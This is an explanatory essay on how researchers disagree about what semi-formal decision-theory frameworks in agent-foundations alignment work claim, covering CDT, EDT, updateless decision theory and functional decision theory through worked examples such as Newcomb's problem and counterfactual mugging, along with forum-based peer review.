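# Disputes about what semi-formal frameworks in alignment research claim

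## What a semi-formal framework is and how people come to disagree about it

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. One branch, agent foundations, studies the mathematics of idealized agents, mainly to understand advanced AI. It draws on decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose), logic, probability and the theory of computation. Researchers have published much of this work as posts on the website LessWrong and, since 2018, on its sister site the AI Alignment Forum, often long before a journal article and sometimes instead of one.

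Many of these posts set out a semi-formal framework, which is a theory that is stated partly in mathematics but leaves at least one component it depends on to intuition or later work. The notation can make such a theory look as exact as a textbook theorem. Readers then argue about whether it is true, sometimes for years, before noticing that they have understood it differently. An interpretive dispute is a disagreement about what a text claims rather than whether the claim is true.

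### One undefined function

Expected utility is the sum, over possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value to the agent. A lottery ticket with a 10% chance of paying $50 has an expected utility of $5 to someone who cares only about money and values every dollar equally. Now suppose a post proposes that an ideal agent picks the act *a* with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ C(a, o) × U(o)

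where the sum runs over outcomes *o*, U(o) is the value of an outcome, and C(a, o) is "the probability of *o* if the agent does *a*". Everything here has a symbol. But the post never defines C beyond the phrase in quotation marks, and that "if" has more than one exact reading.

In causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. To compute C(a, o), one imagines setting the act to *a* while everything the act does not influence, including the past, stays the same. In evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility when the act is treated as evidence about the outcome. C(a, o) is the ordinary conditional probability P(o | a), which is the share of situations in which *o* happens among those in which the agent does *a*.

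These definitions give the same answer for most everyday choices, but they give different answers in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast that the agent would take that box alone. The forecasts are right 99% of the time, whichever way the agent chooses.

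| | Forecast: opaque box alone | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent following EDT treats the choice as evidence about the forecast:

- Opaque box alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So this agent takes one box. (The predictor needn't be anywhere near that good. Any accuracy above 50.05% gives the same result.)

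An agent following CDT reasons that the money is already in the box or already absent, and that nothing done now can change it. Let *p* be the probability, before the choice, that the million is there:

- Opaque box alone: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes comes out exactly $1,000 ahead whatever *p* is, so this agent takes both.

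Defenders of CDT and EDT agree on the arithmetic but disagree about C, so nobody can derive a choice in Newcomb's problem from a post that leaves C undefined. Readers who assume that C is P(o | a) will still be sure that the author favours taking one box, while those who assume the causal version will be equally sure that the author favours taking two. Later theories also change other parts of the formula and have undefined parts of their own. One example is Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), in which agents judge choices by the probabilities they held before any observation.

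### Four questions that arguments run together

Suppose the post concludes that an advanced AI would take only the opaque box, and a commenter replies that this is wrong. The objection could be about meaning, validity, fit or relevance.

- Meaning: what does the text claim? The commenter may have read C causally where the author had conditional probability in mind.
- Validity: does the conclusion follow from the premises? With conditional probability and a 99% accurate predictor it does, by the sum above. With the causal version it doesn't.
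- Fit: do the assumptions hold for the systems the author applies them to? A trained neural network may not choose by maximizing any such sum, and it may never meet a predictor like this one.
- Relevance: does the result answer the right question? A defender of CDT can grant that one-boxers end up richer and still deny that this makes them rational, on the grounds that the predictor has simply arranged to pay people for being irrational. A safety engineer can grant it as well, and ask how it helps anyone control an AI.

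Evidence about one of these often doesn't help settle the others. A correct proof establishes validity but not fit, and an experiment on a real system can reveal poor fit without showing any error in the proof. Meaning comes first in a sense, because people cannot check what follows from C until they agree on what C stands for.

In forum threads, people seldom say which of the four they have in mind, and replies shift from one to another. For example, an author who answers an objection to validity with "that isn't what I meant" has moved the discussion to meaning. Sometimes that is fair, but sometimes it is just easy to do because nobody stated the claim precisely.

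### Why anyone works this way

A researcher may leave a component undefined out of carelessness, or out of honesty about not yet knowing the right definition. Altair (2025), who works in agent foundations, gives a defence of the field close to the second explanation in *Agent foundations*. In the usual picture, scientists look for a theory that explains something they have observed, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms, and those theorems need not describe anything real. Altair wrote that researchers in agent foundations want to understand a real phenomenon, agents, but use almost entirely mathematical methods. Altair thinks this can work because agency, like computation, does not depend on what the thing is made of. The researchers still don't know which mathematical objects are the right ones.

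On this account, AI also reverses the normal scientific situation. People already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the starting conditions of learning algorithms, and want to know what phenomena will result. More data would not resolve that kind of confusion. Altair therefore sees asking about planned experiments as much like asking why nobody has soldered together a prototype.

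Altair's precedent is the theory of computation. Once Alan Turing had a good definition of computing in 1936, people could prove important things about computers without examining one. Two commenters, gjm and dsj, doubted the history. Altair had described Turing as trying to build better computers, but dsj recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing was answering a question in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert. Altair admitted to not being very confident about this. I would not call the correction fatal to the precedent, but it does weaken it somewhat, because Turing had a precisely stated problem on which to test a definition, and agent foundations has nothing as definite.

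A related defence is that people can sketch ideas in mathematics as they do in words. Physicists and economists often write down an equation to help them understand a problem, without following fixed rules. On this view, an undefined C is a placeholder, and a critic who wants it defined immediately is asking for something that should come at the end of the work.

Others worry that people are unusually easily misled by their own mathematical sketches. Someone who finds a model that matches an intuition looks for more matches and stops asking whether the model makes sense from first principles. This is ordinary confirmation bias, but the mathematical notation makes it look respectable. An anonymous commenter replying to Altair's post argued that for every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, a great many similar-looking ones fail, and only observation can tell them apart.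 In the commenter's view, the famous cases of pure mathematics turning out useful are a biased sample, since nobody tells stories about the rest, and computation might be a rare example of a concept that formalizes neatly. The commenter added that researchers can already experiment on humans and on AI models that anyone can query cheaply, and saw no reason to trust a theory of agency about more powerful systems if it tells us nothing about these.

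Another commenter, aysja, answered with a list of ideas that came from first-principles thinking, including Einstein's thought experiments, Galileo's instantaneous velocity and Turing machines, and added that most experiments are discarded too. The anonymous critic replied that scientists then checked such ideas against experiment and threw many away. The critic is right about the physics on the list, so the list can show only that theorists can make a lot of progress before the first test, as long as a test eventually comes.

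Part of the apparent disagreement about fit in the thread was over the word "experiments". Altair explained that it had meant something narrow, like running PyTorch (a software library for training neural networks), and had never meant all contact with reality, though the post's wording had made the misreading easy. Altair constantly worries about whether assumptions match the world, and intends to work out applications once a theory makes strong claims. After a little over three years, Altair did not yet have such a theory and would not be surprised if it took a few more.

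The remaining disagreement was about how long a theory may go untested. Nate Showell compared the field to string theory and asked for testable predictions about current or near-future systems. Cole Wyeth offered the prediction that language models, with no extra training, would do reasonably well at predicting data drawn from the universal distribution, an idealized distribution that favours data short programs can generate. Apparently they do, though Wyeth called the evidence very loose.

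Mathematicians had a version of this argument three decades earlier. Jaffe and Quinn's *Theoretical mathematics* (1993) warned that speculative work does damage when authors present it as proved, because later researchers cannot tell which parts are reliable and get little credit for filling the gaps. They wanted authors to write "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", and to reserve a major share of the credit for whoever supplies the proof. They used William Thurston's theorem about the geometry of three-dimensional spaces as one cautionary example. Thurston replied in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that he had proved it, and that the real product of mathematics is human understanding. His audience lacked the background to follow the proof. At a 1980 workshop he could explain some parts to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's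 lecture before they began to follow, and topologists needed the hour for other parts. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote the essay often forget that he was defending his own work. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn countered that most mathematicians have to rely on the written literature. They also had to answer readers who disagreed about what they had claimed. Saunders Mac Lane worried that they had gone too far in welcoming speculation, while Michael Atiyah read them as hostile to it.

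### Publishing on a forum

Readers of a forum post are often in the position of Thurston's analysts, but they may lack a definition as well as the background. This is partly because of how the forums work. In a 2018 launch post, the team behind the AI Alignment Forum wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that they expected an online forum to provide faster and more comprehensive peer review.

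The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) explains how posts get onto the Forum. About 50 to 100 members can post without review. Anyone else submits to a queue and gets a response within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation for a rejection. Meanwhile, the post is already on LessWrong, where everyone can discuss it and the author can keep editing it. The FAQ uses "peer review" as a gloss on "distributed rating of quality", which in practice largely means votes. Its rule of thumb is that anything a researcher would bring up with a colleague in the lab or at a workshop belongs on the Forum.

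No referee has to approve a post, so readers review it in the comments instead. This can work well, since an objection may appear within hours, directly under the text it concerns, and the author can answer the same day. But the record is messy. Authors can edit silently, so that an old comment objects to a sentence that no longer exists. More careful authors add a correction note, and some offer a bounty, a cash prize for a proof or a counterexample. The full statement of a framework can be spread across a post, its corrections, a few dozen comments and a sequel. Two reasonable people who have each read half of that will disagree about what the framework claims.

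The scrutiny is also patchy. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* says that deep feedback is hard to get for research that stays on the Forum, and a commenter on *Review AI alignment posts* thought that forum comments in general weren't very good at engaging with details.

### Five practices for settling a dispute

Full formalization means supplying every missing definition, so that C becomes one particular function and a reader can prove or refute the conclusion. Whoever does this may choose a definition because it is easy to work with, even though the author meant something else.

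A worked example takes less effort. Someone calculates the answer for a small case, as with the two boxes above. If one reader gets $990,000 against $11,000 and another gets a constant difference of $1,000, they learn that they read C differently, even if neither could have said so beforehand.

A distillation puts the burden of clarification on a reader, who restates another person's scattered work and sets out its claims and proofs explicitly. The author can then say whether that is what they meant. In a survey of 34 early users of the AI Alignment Forum, respondents showed some interest in posts that explain or summarise earlier research, scoring them 3.7 out of 5, but more in new theory, which scored 4.4.

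In journal refereeing, independent experts examine a paper before an editor accepts it. Philosophy journals have long done this for decision theory, but alignment theorists had no journal of their own, and early attempts at an equivalent were small. In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, Shimi, Collman and Perret reviewed Forum posts on their own initiative to see what peer review for the field might look like. The first proceedings of ILIAD, a conference on alignment research, contained nine workshop papers. In April 2026 the organisers of a new Alignment Journal described feedback on informally published work as "extremely uneven", with deep expert review often missing for all but the most popular pieces. They planned to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper and to print a reviewer's summary beside each accepted article. Submissions opened that October, as MacKinlay, Murfet and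 colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal*. In its scope statement, the journal covers decision theory and agent foundations, asks that a conceptual argument be "precise enough to be wrong", and invites accounts of "formalization attempts that failed for an articulable reason".

The last practice is to use a proof assistant, such as Lean or Agda. This software checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, but it cannot check faithfulness, which is whether the formal statement matches what its author meant by the informal one.

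## Updateless decision theory: one algorithm, several readings

In the summer of 2009, people on LessWrong kept referring to timeless decision theory (TDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky had devised but not published. Wei Dai saw little hope that it would appear soon, so he combined ideas from the forum with his own into an alternative, which he presented in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). One commenter there asked what people thought they meant by TDT. Unlike TDT, Dai's theory, which people came to call updateless decision theory, had an algorithm that everyone could read, but they still interpreted it in several ways.

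### The algorithm and its missing part

Dai asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, which takes all the AI's memories and sensory data as input and returns a decision as output. Dai treated the universe as a program that runs S. Choosing an output determines what happens wherever that program runs S on that input, or runs something logically tied to S, such as a predictor's simulation that always gives the same answer.

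McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, a three-page note from 2011, wrote this out with almost all the motivation removed. On receiving input X, the algorithm that Dai later named UDT1 computes, for every possible output Y,

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

and returns the Y with the highest total. The sum runs over E, and the symbols mean the following:

- X is one of a fixed set of inputs that the algorithm might receive, and Y is one of a fixed set of outputs.
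- E is a list of execution histories, one for each program in a list P₁, P₂, and so on. These programs are the possible worlds, and an execution history is a complete record of how one of them runs.
- U(E) is the value of having all the programs run in that way.
- M(X, Y, E) is the "mathematical intuition". It is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on input X. For any given X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1.

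M does the same job as C in the earlier formula and is just as undefined. Dai called uncertainty about mathematical facts an open problem and assumed a subroutine that "somehow" forms the right beliefs. Translating a person's preferences into U was a second open problem, and the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty was a temporary placeholder.

The formula has no step for updating. When an ordinary Bayesian agent learns something, it sets the probability of every incompatible world to zero and rescales the rest. UDT1 keeps all the worlds. If a world never calls S with input X and doesn't depend on the output in any other way, it adds the same amount to the score of every Y, so it doesn't affect the choice. Dai's example is an urn of five red and five white balls. The AI states a probability of red before each draw and earns a logarithmic score for accuracy. Its best output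 is always the share of red among the remaining balls, which is the same probability a Bayesian would give.

### Paying after the coin has landed

The two approaches give different answers to a problem from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and extremely reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks for $100. On heads, it gives $10,000, but only to someone who would have paid the $100 on tails. Omega reports that the coin came up tails and asks for the money. The deal will never be offered again.

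Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. After the toss, paying only costs $100. Some commenters thought that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays has to pay when asked. Others replied that the coin had already landed, and that nothing they did now could change the outcome.

In Dai's version, which swaps heads and tails, the AI starts with $100. S decides whether to pay in the heads world, and a predictor predicts that decision in the tails world. If the predictor is perfect, an AI that pays ends with $0 or $10,100, averaging $5,050, and one that refuses always ends with $100. The difference is again $4,950.

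However, M has to supply the link between the decision and the prediction. Let r be the probability, under M, that Omega predicts payment if S pays, and let s be the probability that Omega predicts payment if S refuses. Paying then beats refusing by $5,000 × (r − s) − $50, so UDT1 pays only if r is more than one percentage point above s. If M contains no such link, r equals s and the agent keeps its $100. The common statement that UDT pays the mugger therefore depends on an assumption about M as well as on the formula.

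### A small game and a bug

Dai had often described UDT1 as finding the best complete function from inputs to outputs, then returning that function's output for the actual input. His original algorithm instead looked for the best output for one input at a time. He had assumed that this would somehow produce the best complete function, but in February 2010 he posted an apparent counterexample in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*.

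Two copies of the agent receive the labels 1 and 2. Each answers A or B without communicating. If their answers differ, each copy gets $10, and otherwise they get nothing. The agent cares about the total.

Copy 1 has to work out what copy 2 will do if copy 1 answers A. The copies run the same code on different inputs, so the code alone doesn't obviously force their answers to match or to differ. If M assigns probability 1 to their answers matching, A and B are each worth $0. If it assigns probability 0, each is worth $20, and at probability 1/2 each is worth $10. Any M that treats the two answers alike produces a tie. A simple tie-breaking rule, such as choosing the alphabetically first answer, then makes both copies answer A, and they win nothing.

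Dai's repair, UDT1.1, sets the input aside at first and compares whole mappings from inputs to outputs:

| Mapping | Copy 1 answers | Copy 2 answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1→A, 2→A | A | A | $0 |
| 1→A, 2→B | A | B | $20 |
| 1→B, 2→A | B | A | $20 |
| 1→B, 2→B | B | B | $0 |

There is still a tie, but it is now harmless because both copies do the same calculation and break the tie the same way. They settle on the same mapping, say the second row, before each copy looks up its own label. In McAllister's notation, M now takes a mapping f in place of X and Y, and the agent maximizes EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

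The idea dates from the beginning, when a commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggested that the AI imagine its creator writing a giant lookup table with the best output for every input, and then return the entry for the input it had received. Nobody seems to have noticed that this could give a different answer from UDT1 until someone described a game with specific numbers.

### Was it a bug?

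McAllister argued that UDT1 could win Dai's game after all. Suppose M makes copy 1 certain that copy 2 will answer B, and copy 2 certain that copy 1 will answer A. Copy 1 then expects $20 from A and $0 from B, so it answers A. Copy 2 answers B by the same reasoning, and they collect the $20.

Nesov called this cheating, since McAllister had picked the winning strategies first and then built them into M. A suitable M can make the agent do anything, including the worst possible thing. McAllister replied that this was an existence proof. Dai had never said where M comes from, so the winning agent with this M was still a UDT1 agent.

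McAllister then tried to reach the same result without assuming the answer, by imposing three conditions on M:

- It is certain about what follows from each output.
- The outcome it expects from the output the agent actually chooses is the outcome that occurs.
- If someone reached in and changed one copy's answer while leaving the other's alone, M would have predicted the result correctly.

McAllister worked through every case, and exactly two versions of M remained. Both win, with copy 1 answering A in one and B in the other.

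These conditions are weaker than they seem. In this game they require only that each copy's answer be the best reply to the other's, which makes the answers a Nash equilibrium, and a Nash equilibrium can be a bad outcome. Suppose an agent sees a coin and chooses $10 or $20, but gets nothing if a simulation shows that it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Always choosing $10 satisfies all three conditions, because an agent that switched to $20 on only one side of the coin would get nothing. UDT1.1 compares the policies directly and chooses $20. McAllister also did not expect the approach to work in general.

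Nesov raised a more basic objection, asking which of the two surviving versions an agent would have. He understood mathematical intuition as one general algorithm that examines a world-program and estimates what follows from a decision. The builder chooses that algorithm and has to accept whatever it concludes. If nothing in the problem indicates which copy will answer A, the algorithm should be uncertain. Nesov answered "More or less" when McAllister restated this view at length and asked whether it was right.

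By then it was clear that McAllister and Nesov had meant different things by UDT1. McAllister meant the class of all agents one could build by filling in M. Nesov meant a partly understood theory in which the right M had yet to be discovered, which he called a science problem, not an engineering problem. On McAllister's reading, Dai's game shows at most that some UDT1 agents lose, while on Nesov's it is evidence about how hard it is to get coordination out of M. The formula fits McAllister's reading better, but Dai's talk of an open problem fits Nesov's.

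Two other contributors had much the same trouble in a later thread about whether the point of UDT1.1 is to choose among equilibria. One offered a test case in which an experimenter tells each of two players which button to press. Both win $500 if both obey, and $100 if only one does. The first contributor thought that UDT1 could not solve this, while the second saw no difficulty, since obeying looks better unless the players' choices are negatively correlated. The first had in mind agents that act only on what they can prove, and UDT1 has no easy proof that a player's own obedience leads to $500. The second was imagining an M that deals in probabilities. The first concluded that only a formal account of mathematical intuition could show whether UDT1 would solve the problem in that setting.

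### What the restatement fixed

McAllister described the note as just a more pedantic version of Dai's posts, but the pedantry was useful because it gave every object a type. Inputs and outputs belong to stated sets, U takes a list of histories and returns a real number, and M returns probabilities that add up to 1. The note also puts UDT1 and UDT1.1 side by side, which shows that only M's arguments and the set of options change between them. One critic had told McAllister that an earlier informal description was not UDT, "and not even a decision theory", but accepted the formal version as an accurate account of Dai's original post.

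Stating the types also let people make specific objections. One objection was that a strategy is really a program, with no fixed sets of inputs and outputs. On that view, M should give the probability of a statement of the form "if the agent's program behaves like B, then the world-program behaves like Y". McAllister answered that the mappings came directly from Dai's post on UDT1.1.

The note doesn't say what M is. In its only footnote, McAllister wrote that Dai generally seems to suppose that M has access to the full source code of every world-program, but that the formalism only requires M to have enough information to "intuit" probabilities. Since Dai had not explained how the intuition works, McAllister left M's access to source code out of the theory.

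### Whether there is anything more to it

In May 2010 a newcomer called AlephNeil thought that Dai's post had buried a simple lesson under a lot of material about AI. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, AlephNeil (2010) drew the standard problems as game trees and reduced UDT to a single instruction, to maximize unconditional expected utility. This means the agent picks the strategy that looks best under the prior, the probabilities it held before observing anything.

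In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver who can predict behaviour will rescue a stranded traveller only if the traveller will pay on reaching town. AlephNeil valued rescue at 10, payment at −1 and being left in the desert at 0. Once in town, the traveller gets 10 by refusing to pay and 9 by paying. But when the policies are compared from the start, a traveller who would pay gets 9, while one who would refuse is left in the desert and gets 0.

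Several readers were unhappy with the post. One had hoped it would explain what UDT is and found only one sentence that did. AlephNeil didn't think there was much more to explain, and said that about a quarter of the reason for posting was to see whether anyone would correct that view. AlephNeil then asked whether the sentence was wrong, was unclear, or left out the hard part, and the reader said it was unclear. Another reader came away more confused than before.

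There is a good case for the third complaint, because AlephNeil's trees serve the same function as M. Each tree has a special kind of node for a predictor, where the branch taken depends on the player's strategy, so whoever draws the tree has already decided what depends on the agent's choice. This caused trouble with the smoking lesion, a problem in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself does no harm. AlephNeil admitted that the obvious tree looks like the one for Newcomb's problem, which would mean the agent should not smoke. But a lesion that makes people choose to smoke must have partly determined their source code, and AlephNeil took UDT to ignore such interference, so the tree should be different and the agent should smoke. A reader who otherwise liked the summary thought that redrawing the problem to get the correct answer "seems like cheating".

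AlephNeil's instruction to choose a strategy is also closer to UDT1.1 than to the 2009 post it was meant to explain. In a different thread, another reader got the impression from Dai's original posts that UDT by definition computes the best policy in advance, and had to be told that this came only with UDT1.1.

### What S stands for

The discussion under AlephNeil's post also uncovered a misreading by Nesov, whom AlephNeil credited as a co-originator of the theory. Nesov believed that UDT doesn't search the world for copies of the agent, and that whoever states the problem has to mark the places where the agent's decision matters. AlephNeil asked whether the agent would take both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor examines a program T that has the same source code as S but a different name. Nesov thought someone had to settle this by hand before giving the problem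 to UDT.

Dai replied that he had intended something else. In his version, the agent knows its own source code through quining, a programming trick that lets a program contain a description of itself. The agent is supposed to work out for itself which parts of the world are logically related to it. Dai blamed his notation. The "S" in his examples stood for the agent's actual code, but it looked like a special symbol meaning "a copy of the agent goes here". Nesov wrote that he now understood, and added corrections to his earlier comments.

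Dai settled this in one comment, because the question was what he had meant. He couldn't settle how the agent recognizes its relatives, and said there that his method for this apparently had problems he didn't know how to solve.

### Before which observation?

The phrase "the probabilities held before any observation" is also less definite than it sounds. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If the probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is p, paying earns $4,950 × (1 − p) on average and refusing earns $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%.

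Another commenter used this to pose a dilemma. If the agent uses a prior from before it knew which of the two it would meet, it ignores something it now knows. If it uses its current knowledge, which includes that the coin landed tails, paying is a pure loss. A third person replied that the agent should do what its past self would have committed it to do in this situation, and that meeting Omega is much more likely than meeting Omega while No-mega is also watching. That is reasonable as advice, but it leaves open how far back the past self goes. Dai's formalism has an answer of a kind, since U and the list of programs are fixed when someone builds the agent, but people have no comparable moment.

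In the usual special case, U(E) is a weighted sum of how well each world goes, and the weights are the probabilities of the worlds. The prior is therefore part of U, while M, the part of the formula that looks like a probability, represents only beliefs about what follows from a decision. Dai also allowed functions U that don't split up in this way, and for those it is unclear what "the prior" refers to.

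### All your copies at once

In November 2010 another forum member, cousin_it, offered an explanation based on identity. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake a woman once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and erase her memory in between. On cousin_it's account, Dai's idea is that when she wakes up, she can act as if there were no fact about whether it is Monday or Tuesday. cousin_it writes that "you're all your copies at once", at least until you learn which one you are.

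A reader objected that in counterfactual mugging the agent does learn which world it is in, and still pays. The reply was that the slogan needed adjusting. The relevant thing in the heads world is whatever computation determines Omega's payment, not a copy of the agent who sees heads. That computation might be a simulation, or anything else that provably gives the same answer.

Another reader thought UDT would be a disaster in a casino, where a player needs to notice which cards have come up. But UDT lets the player's choice depend on the cards. The choice made on seeing one hand has no effect on worlds where the player holds another, so those worlds drop out of the comparison and UDT recommends the same choice as ordinary updating.

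McAllister had suggested a very different picture that June, in which a UDT agent might care only about the actual world, and only about whether its act maximizes a certain fixed function. On this view the agent is the ultimate deontologist, someone who judges acts by a rule and not by their results. It pays Omega, gets nothing in return, and is satisfied because it did the right thing. McAllister first titled the post "UDT agents are deontologists" and later changed "are" to "as", to make clear that he was offering a way to view the agents and not a discovery about them. Both pictures are compatible with the same formula, so the choice between them can't be settled by calculation.

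### The wiki changes its mind

The LessWrong wiki's entry on UDT has given two accounts of the problem UDT is meant to solve. In an earlier version, the fundamental problem was the need to treat the agent as part of the world it makes decisions in. According to that version, CDT treats the agent's choice as if nothing caused it. Later editors replaced this with the problem of dynamic inconsistency, which means wanting one thing in advance and another when the time comes. CDT and EDT agents typically refuse to pay the counterfactual mugger, although they would have agreed to if asked early enough.

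Both purposes have some basis in Dai's post, which put the agent inside the world-program and removed updating. But the two purposes imply different standards for the theory. If UDT is meant to describe an agent that is part of the world, an undefined M is a serious failure, because the agent uses M to work out how the world depends on what it does. If UDT is meant to make an agent consistent over time, choosing a policy in advance achieves most of that, whatever M turns out to be. One early commenter complained that achieving this consistency was "rather vacuous", because a theory that always follows the best prior policy is consistent more or less by definition.

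The later version also treats M as an ordinary conditional probability. It presents EDT as maximizing expected utility given both the action and the observations, UDT1 as dropping the observations, and UDT1.1 as conditioning on a whole policy. Nate Soares has described Dai as holding out for roughly this kind of approach, whereas functional decision theory, a later relative of UDT, relies on causal graphs. The later version still lists uncertainty about logical facts as unformalized, and nobody can calculate the conditional probabilities without formalizing it.

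McAllister's note is careful, but an earlier version of the wiki still miscited it for the claim that a UDT1.1 agent gathers evidence about the parts of its own algorithm that it does not control. The note contains nothing about gathering evidence. It does mention mappings that the algorithm may "(for all it knows)" be implementing, and someone may have read too much into those words.

### Dai's own list

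Fourteen years after his first post, Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, was no longer sure that UDT was even on the right track. He thought that academic philosophers might have taken more interest if the theory's advocates had presented it as a source of new puzzles instead of a clear advance. He listed seven problems, and knew of no definitive solution to any of them:

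- People have indexical values, meaning that they care about themselves in particular, or about here and now. UDT avoids the resulting inconsistencies only because U takes whole world histories and has no place for "me".
- Agents may race to commit themselves first, and this can happen in the order of their reasoning as well as in time. Suppose two players each demand a share of $10 and get nothing if the demands exceed the total. A weak player can demand $9, on the expectation that a stronger one will simulate this and settle for $1. The obvious remedy is for the stronger player to ignore what it has computed as well as what it has observed, but it is not clear how to make that work.
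- UDT turns disagreements about probability in cases like Sleeping Beauty into differences of preference. Dai asked whether that is correct, and where the preferences would come from.
- A few CDT agents can do better than the UDT agents around them. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, let mutual cooperation pay 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and the victim 0. If one agent in ten follows CDT and nobody knows which, the UDT agents may all cooperate and average 2.7, while the CDT agents defect and average 4.6.
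- Game theory in general is more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.
- UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols. Humans can't, so it is unclear how they should reason about being correlated with anyone.
- Nobody has settled how to define a logical counterfactual, a statement of what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output from its actual one. Nor is it known whether any definition, put into a theory of this kind, leads to reasonable decisions. M was supposed to supply the answers to exactly such questions in 2009.

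## Functional decision theory and its critics

An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) needs logical counterfactuals, the last item on Dai's list, for every choice it makes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, introduced FDT in March 2017. In a short announcement, *New paper* (2017), MIRI said that FDT did better than all earlier theories in every problem examined. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) gave the fullest statement of the theory that October, in *Functional Decision Theory*. They wrote for academic philosophers, and a few responded, which is unusual for work of this kind.

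### One formula and one graph

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with an expected utility sum that has the same gap as C(a, o) in the first example, and they present EDT, CDT and FDT as different ways of filling it. An FDT agent takes the action *a* that gives the highest value of

E(V | do(N = a))

- V is the value of the outcome, and E(V | …) is the expected value under the supposition after the bar.
- N is a variable in the agent's own picture of the world. It stands for the output of the FDT procedure, run on the agent's current beliefs and observations.
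- do(N = a) is an operation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for reasoning about causes. The agent sets N to *a*, follows the arrows of a graph G that lead away from N, and recalculates everything it reaches. Everything else stays as it was.

A CDT agent does the same with a variable for its physical act in place of N, and the arrows in its graph stand only for causes. In Newcomb's problem, no arrow leads from the act to the money. An FDT agent's graph has arrows from N to both the act and the prediction, so setting N to "one box" makes the opaque box 99% likely to be full. The expected payoffs are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the agent takes one box.

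FDT and EDT agents act differently when an outcome is correlated with their decision but doesn't depend on it, either causally or logically. In XOR blackmail, a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He then sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either the rumour is false and she will pay, or the rumour is true and she won't.

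Let *t* be the probability of termites. Someone who would pay gets the letter only when the house is sound, and loses t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000 on average. Someone who would refuse gets it only when the house has termites, and loses t × $1,000,000 on average. Refusing therefore saves an average of (1 − t) × $1,000. An EDT agent that receives the letter still pays, because paying would be proof that the house is sound. An FDT agent refuses, because its graph has no arrow from N to the termites.

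### Supposing the impossible

The arrows in G stand for what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems that compute the same function both depend subjunctively on that function's output. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither influences the other. If both happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and painting one green would not change the other's color. A good predictor is like the second calculator because she works out what the agent's decision function will return, whereas a lesion that causes cancer computes nothing.

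Logic determines a function's output, so if FDT returns "one box" on a certain input, there is no possible world in which it returns "two boxes" on that input. Yet the agent has to suppose that there is one in order to compare its options. Yudkowsky and Soares first write the theory with an operator called "true", which would adjust all of an agent's beliefs to fit a false mathematical statement, but they admit that it isn't clear how to define this operator. They avoid the problem by assuming that the agent is given the graph G, just as a CDT agent is given its causal graph. Pearl explained how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody has done this for the wider kind of dependence that G represents. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT.

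They also considered asking what would happen if the agent used a different decision function, which is at least possible. But the predictor has modelled the function the agent actually uses. For the prediction to match the choice, the agent would have to imagine predictors behaving as if its actual function gave the different function's answers, which requires the same impossible supposition as before.

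FDT therefore has a gap in the same place as UDT, except that someone has to draw arrows instead of supplying M. Once they are drawn, the answer follows by ordinary calculation, which makes the paper look more finished than Dai's posts. But, as with AlephNeil's game trees, drawing the arrow from N to the prediction already settles Newcomb's problem.

### How FDT differs from UDT

People often use the names FDT and UDT interchangeably, with some justification. The formula above picks one action for the observation at hand, as UDT1 did. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their preferred version compares whole policies, as UDT1.1 does, and that the difference matters only in certain multi-agent problems that the paper doesn't discuss. In both versions, an observation changes which variable the agent sets. It doesn't make the agent discard the worlds in which it would have seen something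 else, so FDT is updateless in roughly Dai's sense.

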